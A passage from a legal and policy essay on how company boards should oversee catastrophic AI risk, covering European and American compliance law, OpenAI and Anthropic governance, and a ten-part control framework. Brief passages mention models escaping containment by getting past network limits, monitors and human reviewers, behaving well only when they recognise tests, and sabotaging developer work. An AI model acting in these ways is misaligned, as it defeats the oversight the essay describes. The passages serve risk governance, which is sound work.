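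The main limitation is the phrase "high-risk". The EU's AI Act uses it for safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, recruitment and policing. Being powerful does not make a general-purpose model high-risk in this sense, since the Act deals with such models separately. If a developer's model escaped from a test environment, or helped a customer make a pathogen, article 437-bis would probably not apply. It could apply if the developer had supplied the model as the control system for a power grid. Italian judges may not extend a criminal offence by analogy to cases it does not cover.

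Within its scope, though, the offence is much stricter than Delaware's duty of oversight. A director whose gross negligence left a high-risk system without necessary safeguards could in principle go to prison in Italy, while an equally careless Delaware director would usually not have to pay damages. Rinaldini worries that judges may read gross negligence too broadly and punish unforeseeable technical errors. The concern is reasonable because safety standards in this field change every few months. The requirement of a concrete danger does not remove the concern, because a diligent developer can create such a danger by mistake.

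A company must first list its AI systems and work out which are high-risk. If none is, Rinaldini thinks it may be enough to record that conclusion in the risk assessment. Otherwise the organisational model should cover matters such as human supervision, incidents, suppliers and records of who decided what. Those records could also help victims, because the decree that created the offence lets injured people obtain a system's technical documentation. NT+ Diritto reports that the decree also introduces a presumption of causation in civil claims.

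### Adequate and reasonable procedures in the United Kingdom

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business. Its only defence is to prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Official guidance sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, checks on business partners, communication and training, and monitoring and review.

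In 2018 a London jury considered the defence in the contested trial of Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees. Its managing director had paid £10,000 to a project manager at a client's property adviser to help win contracts worth £6 million, and had arranged to pay more. A new chief executive discovered the arrangement, stopped the last payment, introduced an anti-bribery policy and reported the company to the police. Skansen argued that a small business working from one open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. It had general policies on honest dealing, its contracts prohibited bribery, and several people had to approve payments.

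The jury convicted Skansen, which had no specific anti-bribery policy at the time of the payments, no record of training staff on the Act and nobody responsible for compliance. The judge imposed no punishment because the company was dormant and had no assets. Juries do not give reasons, so the case offers little precise guidance, but it suggests that good values and ordinary financial controls are not enough if a company has never addressed the particular risk. It also shows that improvements made after the offence cannot establish the defence, although American prosecutors would have given credit for them.

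Many lawyers criticised the prosecution because it punished a company for coming forward. If self-reporting leads to a conviction, managers who discover a problem have a reason to keep quiet.

Since 1 September 2025, large organisations have also been liable for failing to prevent fraud. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The offence applies when an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation has a defence if it had "reasonable" procedures, or if it was reasonable to have none. According to the official guidance, failing to assess the risk at all will rarely be reasonable. The guidance also warns that following it closely may not be enough if a company has not addressed a risk specific to it.

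An AI developer could be liable for this offence if its staff tried to win a contract by dishonestly telling a British customer that a model had passed a safety test, unless the developer had reasonable procedures to prevent such lies. It would not be liable under this law if it skipped the test but said nothing false about it.

### The tests the three countries share

The three systems grew up separately and serve different purposes, yet their criteria overlap heavily.

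| Test | United States | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Periodic, and it shapes the whole programme | The model identifies activities where crimes could occur | A central principle for both offences |
| Independence | Head of compliance has direct access to the board | Supervisory body has its own powers | Fraud guidance recommends direct access to the board or chief executive |
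| Resources | Adequate for the task, and compared with spending on the business | Supervisory body needs the means to do its work | Proportionate to the risk |
| Testing | Monitoring, audits and periodic evaluation | Regular checks that the model works | Monitoring and review |
| Response to failure | Investigate, discipline and change the programme | Revise the model after significant violations | Learn from incidents and investigations |

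Officials in these systems ask whether a company's compliance choices follow from its own assessment of the danger. If a company rates a risk as severe but assigns one junior employee to it, that rating is evidence against the company. None of the systems requires a set number of compliance staff or a set share of revenue for compliance. The test is more exact than the word "adequate" in the Italian Civil Code, but it still leaves the board considerable freedom.

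Risk assessment probably matters most, because a company cannot know which controls to test, or how much independence and money they need, until it has decided what could go wrong. But the company makes this assessment itself, so managers who want fewer controls can describe the danger as remote. An official who examines the programme years later may find it hard to show that they were wrong at the time.

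### Are compliance programmes mostly for show?

Some critics think this approach rewards paperwork. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics when it collapsed in an accounting fraud. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and that companies may adopt them largely to look legitimate and reduce their liability. Judges and prosecutors cannot easily tell whether anyone follows a written policy, so companies have an incentive to spend money on the parts of a programme that officials can see.

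Early statistical work supported this suspicion. In 2002 Marie McKendall and two colleagues compared companies' ethics programmes with their violations of American workplace safety law, and did not find that companies with more developed programmes broke the law less. But companies with dangerous operations or past violations have more reason to build a programme, so a programme that works can look ineffective in such comparisons.

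Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School avoided this problem by testing one control directly. In a study published in 2020, he contacted the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 companies to see how they handled inquiries. About a fifth had faults that would have hindered someone trying to report misconduct. The result gives some support to both sides. Most hotlines worked, but a company with a faulty one could still have listed it in its compliance documents. The test was also cheap, and any of these companies could have run it on its own hotline.

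Other research suggests that programmes can work under the right conditions. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law. They found that formal systems had some effect, but managers' commitment and resources mattered a great deal. The businesses reported on themselves, so the data may make them look better than they are. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. The plants were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them closely.

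Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy (2023) studied companies that had settled with American prosecutors and found that those with a government-appointed monitor committed roughly a fifth fewer violations while the monitor was there. The improvement largely disappeared after the monitor left. This is fairly good evidence that a company can reduce its violations by changing its internal practices, but it also suggests that the company may not keep those changes when nobody is checking.

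The critics are therefore right that the existence of a programme proves very little, but courts should still consider programmes, giving most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. American prosecutors already ask whether a company has stopped or changed any deals because of compliance concerns. A company may honestly answer no if it has had no bad proposals, but that becomes hard to believe after several years in a risky business. A frontier developer whose safety staff had never delayed or altered a release would have similar difficulty persuading prosecutors that no release had warranted it.

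## Whose losses must the board count?

Directors must count the company's losses, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. An AI catastrophe could do many times that much damage, so a board that considers only the company may reasonably reject a safety control that would be worth its cost to society. Statutes can close part of this gap, and a company can also change its directors' duties through its charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering profit in safety decisions, while Anthropic has mainly changed who chooses its directors.

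### A control that is worth buying for everyone except the company

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that one of its models will cause $10 trillion of harm. A control that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

The control prevents an expected $5 billion of harm to society a year (0.05% of $10 trillion), which is $3 billion more than it costs. But the company can lose only $500 billion in the disaster, because it then goes bankrupt and its shareholders do not have to pay the rest. The control therefore saves the company an expected $0.25 billion a year (0.05% of $500 billion), so the company would lose $1.75 billion a year by buying it.

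Without the control, this developer's risk structure is adequate if the law measures adequacy by the company's value, but inadequate if the law measures it by public safety.

A more valuable company has more to lose, but the control would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $4 trillion. Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). At $2 trillion, the control would save the company $1 billion a year, half of what it costs.

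The gap also grows with the size of the disaster. If the harm were $100 trillion, the control would be worth $50 billion a year to society but still only $0.25 billion to the company. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, making it ten times worse gives the board no further financial reason to prevent it.

TEPCO seems to be an exception, since the Tokyo District Court's award of 13.32 trillion yen was several times the company's stock-market value before the Fukushima accident. TEPCO could lose that much only because the Japanese government kept it in business with public money so it could keep paying compensation. Without a similar rescue, victims of an AI disaster would bear any losses the developer could not pay for.

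### Reputation, regulation and deaths

The example leaves out other losses that could change a board's decision. The same control might prevent smaller accidents that would drive customers away. If it also cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss of business by 3.5 percentage points, it would reduce the company's expected losses by another $1.75 billion a year, and the company would break even. Regulators might also ban a model after an accident far smaller than a catastrophe, which would give the board another reason to pay for the control. These losses still cannot exceed the company's value, but they make it easier to defend the control as good for the company. The business judgment rule would probably protect directors who bought it for such reasons. The limit on company losses therefore has less effect on how much directors are allowed to spend than on how much they are required to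 spend.

The $10 trillion also includes a price for human lives. American regulators value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess new rules, so the harm in the example could be nearly a million deaths and no other damage. Many people would think it indecent to weigh those deaths against $2 billion a year. But deaths count in a calculation of the company's interests only through compensation claims, penalties and lost business, and the company's value limits how much it can lose in these ways.

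The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of 0.1%, which nobody can measure. If the risk were 0.8%, the control would pay for itself even if the board counted only the company's own losses. Some heads of AI companies have given much higher estimates of the risk from AI as a whole. A board that attributed a large part of that risk to its own models could not easily argue that the control was bad value for shareholders.

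The limit matters least for measures that inform the board about danger. Regular reports cost a tiny fraction of $2 billion, and directors cannot make the calculation without knowing what their models can do. The limit matters most for expensive measures, such as postponing a release for months or reserving a large share of the company's computing power for safety work.

### Rules that apply whatever they cost

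Directors may not treat a fine as the price of breaking the law, so if a statute required the $2 billion control, they would have to buy it however small the penalty. The legislature would already have decided that the control was worth its cost, so the board would not have to compare the company's losses with society's.

California's SB 53 works this way only in part, because each developer writes the framework it must follow. A board that considers only the company's value has no reason to promise a $2 billion control in that framework, so the company's own losses can still determine what the law requires of it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is less prone to this problem because it covers risks to society whether or not they threaten the provider. But its effect depends largely on how firmly the AI Office challenges the risk criteria companies set for themselves under the European Code.

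### Shareholders who own a little of everything

A different argument is that the catastrophe would hurt shareholders after all, because large pension and index funds own shares in thousands of companies and would lose money if an AI developer damaged the rest of the economy. Suppose other listed companies would bear $5 trillion of the harm in the example. The control would cost a fund that owns 1% of every listed company $20 million a year, but would save it $2.5 million on its shares in the developer and $25 million on its other shares. The fund should want the developer to buy the control, even though it is a bad investment for the developer alone.

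James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to adopt this reasoning. He argued that sensible investors diversify, that the value of a diversified portfolio follows the economy, and that directors must therefore manage a company for the good of the economy. He proposed applying the rule first to companies large enough to affect the economy. Institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, held Meta shares worth about $67.6 billion, so he would gain much more than those investors if Meta prospered in ways that harmed the economy.

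Much of McRitchie's complaint concerned risk management. He alleged that Meta dealt with community safety and human rights only where they posed a risk to Meta. The board had no mandate to monitor the risks that the company's business created for the economy. Its directors had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares. The directors did not deny that they managed Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as owners of Meta, but replied that Delaware law required them to do so.

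In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) agreed with the directors and dismissed the case. Under Delaware law, directors owe duties to the company and "its" stockholders, which Laster read to mean investors in that company, whatever else they own. The Delaware Supreme Court has assumed the same in its decisions, so a lower court could not have adopted McRitchie's rule. Laster remarked that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that a business imposes on others and does not pay. A factory, for example, can profit from pollution if its neighbours bear most of the damage. The usual remedies are regulation and taxes.

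The decision is a serious obstacle to using directors' duties under Delaware law to prevent catastrophe, because a board that monitors only the dangers to its own company apparently does what the law requires.

McRitchie's rule would have been an awkward way to protect the public anyway. Harm to people who own no shares would have counted only if it affected the markets. Directors with large holdings in their own company would have had to prove in court that their decisions did not harm the economy. An AI developer would have answered that its models make the economy grow, and a judge would have had to decide whether the growth was worth the risk.

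Laster offered supporters of the idea an alternative. Delaware law lets a company's founders and shareholders change directors' duties through the charter, so they can require the board to consider the wider economy.

### How weakly the balancing duty binds

Delaware also offers an alternative, the public benefit corporation. Under section 362 of the state's General Corporation Law, such a company names a public benefit in its charter. Section 365 requires the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Victims of a catastrophe would be among the people affected. In the example, the directors could weigh the full $5 billion a year against the cost of the control, without having to justify the control as good for shareholders.

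The directors could also refuse to buy the control. The statute does not set the weight of each interest. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the balancing duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Many sensible people would hesitate to spend $2 billion a year on a risk of one in a thousand, so a board that studied the control and rejected it would almost certainly satisfy the duty.

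Section 365 also provides that directors owe no duty to the members of the public whose interests they must balance. Under section 367, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from damages as far as the law allows, but a charter cannot excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Since 2020, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest has not counted as either for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. A shareholder would therefore have little hope of recovering damages from directors just for neglecting the public, although the ordinary duty of oversight would still apply.

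The public benefit corporation form protects directors who choose caution more than it encourages them to choose it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public. Similarly, the board of an AI developer with this form could delay a profitable release and say openly that it did so for the public's sake.

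A public benefit corporation's named benefit may not favour caution either. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could cite that purpose to justify either postponing a model or releasing it quickly to keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. There is little experience to show how courts would treat such arguments. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News gives as earlier examples, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and sell much less dangerous products.

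### OpenAI's rule against considering profit

OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware go well beyond a balancing duty. According to the California agreement, the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same commitment.

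Under this rule, OpenAI's board could not reject the control in the example on the ground that shareholders would lose $1.75 billion a year. It could still give the cost some weight, since money spent on the control cannot go to other work that serves the mission. It could also argue that humanity would be worse off if OpenAI fell behind a reckless competitor, but it would have to make that argument honestly and without considering the effect on the share price.

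The rule might also help a shareholder prove bad faith, because a charter binds directors, unlike the cybersecurity guidance in the SolarWinds case and the committee guidelines in the Citigroup case. If OpenAI's directors knowingly put revenue ahead of the mission in a safety decision, they would break the company's charter. The rule would help less with a claim that directors failed to build a risk structure, because it governs what they consider when they decide and does not specify which tests or reports they must have.

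The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee provides a second safeguard. The committee can halt a release, and the agreement with the California Attorney General gives it a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI's containment failure of 2026 offers some evidence of how well the committee uses its powers.

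Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes these terms as the most important improvements on OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit without control. The campaign also identifies several weaknesses:

- When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The same people must ignore profit in safety decisions and pursue it in others. The agreement requires them to take annual training on the difference.
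- The agreement does not fully define the committee's powers, and refers to a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.
- Shareholders can remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so they could punish directors who put safety first.
- The nonprofit will receive more shares if the corporation's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the nonprofit, which is supposed to restrain the business, a financial reason to prefer speed.

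The rule is also limited to safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict. A more common difficulty may be deciding what counts as a safety issue. If managers want to move computing power from safety research to a new product, they could present the change as an ordinary budget decision, and directors who accepted that description would be free to consider profit.

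Investors may eventually press for looser terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has relied more on changing who elects its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors ordinarily answer to shareholders, who elect them, can remove them and often pay them in shares. The Trust partly breaks that link by owning a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

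Directors elected by the Trust owe the same duties as other directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, without the special rule for safety decisions that OpenAI accepted. That duty remained after the company listed its shares. In the example, Anthropic's directors could buy the control or reject it, but either way they would have to count the cost to shareholders. The Trust makes buying it more likely only if it picks directors who care about the public's losses.

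Those shareholders now have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it must still meet if the board delays a major model. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little in the filing about risks to anyone other than investors. That is largely because securities law is designed to inform investors and so focuses on dangers to the company, much as Delaware's duties do.

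*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

The Trust must also fill its seats. In early October 2026, before the offering, it had the right to elect four of seven directors but had left one of those seats vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

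Anthropic's safety policy gives the Trust one more direct role. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments and its plans for a model are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An outside check is sensible here because any developer in a race can make that claim. But the requirement comes from a company policy, which is usually much easier to change than a charter.

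| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | The mission only | Shareholders' money, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who elects the directors | The nonprofit | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders can normally decide the rest |
| Outside check on releases | The nonprofit's committee can halt any release | The Trust must approve some risk reports |
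| Shareholders' power over the arrangement | Can remove up to a third of the board in twelve months | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |

OpenAI's rule comes closer to requiring the control in the example, because it removes the most obvious reason to refuse it. Anthropic's arrangement could still produce safer decisions if its trustees choose better directors, but a court could not order them to. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary business corporations, so their boards have no comparable duty to consider the public. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so its own potential losses might come close to justifying the control. A smaller company of the same kind would pay for the control only if a statute required it.

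## What would adequate controls against catastrophic AI risk consist of?

Ten components would cover most of what the legal tests require, from a board committee that monitors catastrophic risk to a budget large enough to fund the work. Delaware law would probably accept a minimal version in which directors receive regular reports and discuss them, but an engineer would want evidence that the structure still works when one part fails. In 2026 an independent panel gave no leading developer more than a C+ for safety, and nobody has yet shown that existing controls are sufficient for the most capable models.

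### The ten components

No single law lists all ten, so the table draws them from the company-law cases, compliance rules and AI statutes. The last column matters because a judge will usually have to assess the structure from its documents alone, years after the events.

| Component | What it does | Legal support | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee with a written mandate | Makes named directors responsible for following catastrophic risk | *Marchand*; European Code | Mandate, meeting schedule, minutes, papers the members received |
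| Capability tests with thresholds set in advance | Finds dangerous abilities and settles beforehand what a result will mean | SB 53; RAISE Act; Article 55 | Thresholds dated before the tests, full results, version of the model tested |
| Safety staff independent of product teams | Lets people with no stake in the launch judge the danger | European Code; Siemens judgment | Reporting lines, who sets their pay, written objections and replies |
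| Internal audit reporting to the board | Checks whether the other controls work | Milan ruling of 2024; European Code | Audit plan, findings, dates on which managers fixed them |
| Escalation rules with deadlines | Gets a warning quickly to someone who can act | *Caremark*; Siemens judgment | Log of warnings, with times and responses |
| Authority to pause training or release | Stops work while people investigate | European Code, if a model fails the company's own criteria | Written power, rehearsals, past pauses and reasons for restarting |
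| Control of internal use | Limits what staff and models can do before release | SB 53; RAISE Act | Access lists, activity logs, summaries sent to the state |
| Incident reporting | Informs the authorities and helps prevent a repeat | SB 53; RAISE Act; Article 55 | Register of incidents and near misses, official reports |
| Protected whistleblowing | Carries concerns past managers who would suppress them | SB 53; US Sentencing Guidelines | Complaints, investigations, quarterly updates to directors |
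| Budget and staff | Gives the other components people and computing power | European Code; US Sentencing Guidelines | Yearly allocations, refused requests, unfilled posts |

The authority to pause has the weakest legal support. The American statutes do not require it, and OpenAI's safety committee gets its power to halt a release from agreements with two attorneys general.

The components of adequate controls depend on each other. Suppose a developer's board committee decides in March that beginners must not complete more than 25% of a set of laboratory tasks with a new model's help. They complete 10% without it. In June, testers find that beginners complete 30% with the model. Under the committee's procedure, the testers must tell the head of safety the same day, and the head of safety must restrict the model to a short list of named staff. The committee then has 72 hours to meet. If it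 doesn't, the restriction stays in force, so the committee cannot lift it by doing nothing. These numbers are invented, but a board that had set similar ones in advance would know what the result meant. The procedure would still fail if the developer had no budget for the trial, or if it did not control internal use, because hundreds of employees might then have had the model since April.

Developers disagree about how precise the thresholds should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, describes the abilities that call for stronger protection but does not specify in advance which tests will be used to determine whether a model has them. Anthropic considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It has had to revise its threshold for AI that automates AI research more than once in 2026, which supports that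 view. But a vague threshold is easy to reinterpret when a test result is inconvenient. A reasonable compromise would let the company change a threshold only before it sees the test results, and would require it to record the date and reasons.

A power to pause also needs conditions for restarting. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, but ended the pause before updating its framework. If the board had set those conditions when the pause began, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI met them.

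### Records that show someone thought about the problem

A developer can keep complete records without taking the danger seriously. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge and that serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. They recommend that AI developers record how they engaged with safety problems, as well as whether they followed procedure, and explain the trade-offs they made between risks. They also want defined roles that keep developers from using automated procedures to settle questions about risk.

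The DO-178C standard for aircraft software offers a more technical model. It requires developers to document software throughout its life so that auditors can trace a requirement through to the finished code. An auditor at an AI developer should similarly be able to start from a decision to release a model and find the tests behind it, the exact version tested and the safeguards in place at the time. The record may be useless if it omits the version, because developers often keep training a model after its first tests. Good results for a version tested in April prove little about the one customers receive in July.

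Kierans and colleagues argue that this transparency would also reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That seems right for a company whose records show careful work. But a careless company has good reason to fear such records, so a voluntary documentation standard would mainly attract the developers that need it least.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Someone has to check that these components work, and it should not be the people who built them. Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to a model called the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts it to AI companies:

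- Research and product teams create the risks and manage them from day to day. At a research laboratory, the person leading each project would be responsible for the risks of that project.
- Risk and compliance staff advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their judgements.
- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

Internal audit is the part of these controls that matters most to directors' duties. Non-executive directors work part-time, and the executives who inform them may prefer to report good news. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how audit gives the board a second source of information. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells them about the size of the risks.

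He suggests that the auditors could compare a developer's tests with those of its competitors to find dangers that nobody has looked for. They could sit in on discussions of test results and object when people who want to release the model explain away a bad result. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security, and read documents and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. They wouldn't need to know how to build a model, but they would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a flawed test. Few people have experience of both internal auditing and advanced AI.

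There is little evidence that this arrangement reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the three lines model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps companies achieve their risk objectives. There is a little more evidence on internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample was small, and managers may perceive a fall in risk after an audit even if risk has not fallen.

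The model also has well-known faults. Research teams gain more from a successful launch than from a cautious one. Risk staff may know less than the researchers they must challenge, or see only what those researchers choose to show them, and senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors. With several layers of control, everyone may assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. Schuett regards these as reasons to implement the model carefully, and he is probably right. Internal audit costs little compared with training an AI model, and without it a board has to trust the managers it supervises.

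Anthropic's arrangement shows how hard it is to separate running a safety policy from checking compliance with it. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and interprets what it means, but is also among those who receive reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff send those reports to at least one other person who does not work under the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so the company could pass it despite making a bad decision.

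### What developers actually have

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the Institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall results and the results for the three areas closest to the components above.

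| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
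| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The panel's specific findings are more useful to a board than the grades:

- **Testing.** None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, which is the kind of trial in the example above. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations.
- **Internal use.** OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its own use of a model. Some of that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.
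- **Authority.** Reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions.
- **Whistleblowing.** Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints.

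Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. But someone has to make the final decision, and executives who answer to a board are a defensible choice. Requiring the leaders to send any rejection to the board committee before the release, with written reasons, would achieve most of what the Institute wants.

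The grades deserve some caution. A company that publishes little may have better controls than outsiders can see, and the Institute could not check what companies said about themselves or assess their spending on protecting models from theft. Some indicators measure opinions or cooperation, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence or answered the Institute's questionnaire. A shareholder could not prove inadequate organisation in court with a failing grade alone. The findings about missing audits and unclear authority are better evidence, because the company's own records would confirm or refute them.

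### Estimating a risk that has never happened

A developer's board cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe from past ones, as a factory estimates injuries, because no AI model has caused one. The lack of catastrophes so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If frontier developers have operated for a combined 20 years, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no catastrophe even if each developer had a 14% chance of causing one each year. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance per developer is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 combined years without a catastrophe, and even then the earlier years would involve much weaker models.

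Testing provides more data but has a similar limit. If 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts might still succeed about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Schuett warns that estimates would become even less reliable if models could recognise tests and behave well only during them.

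Boards therefore need methods that do not rely on past catastrophes. One is to break a possible accident into steps. To escape, a model might have to get past a network restriction, a software monitor and a human reviewer. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single weakness can defeat all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. Even without precise figures, this exercise shows directors that they should ask what the safeguards have in common.

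Near misses are another source of evidence because they are far more frequent than disasters. Rehearsals also provide evidence. Executives respond to an invented theft or escape of a model while observers record how long each step takes. If a company finds that it needs two days to identify who can shut down a model, it has found an important weakness without having to estimate how likely an escape is.

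These methods will not produce a number that a court can compare with a legal limit. They are also vulnerable to wishful thinking, because the people who choose the scenarios can leave out the worst ones. But they are more useful to the board than a guessed percentage for "catastrophe". The Siemens judgment and the Italian cases concern whether a company organised itself properly, and a board can show that without knowing the exact risk.

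### If no control is proven

Suppose a developer has every component in the table, but its safety staff report that they cannot show the next model will be safe. Adequate controls could then mean either going ahead with the best available precautions or not going ahead.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was closer to the stricter answer, implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks at acceptable levels. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, delaying if necessary. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

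Anthropic's reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it was binding.

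Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they were at first unhappy with the new policy but came to prefer it to the old one. They would rather have an honest account of the risk than a promise to pause that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They thought the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

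The argument that competitors already create the same risk is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can already get the same help with a weapon from another company's model, one more model may add little risk. But a model that escapes or sabotages its developer's work is a new source of danger, however careless competitors are. If four developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of such an accident, a fifth with the same chance raises the total from about 0.4% to about 0.5%. A board should not let managers use the misuse argument to excuse weak containment.

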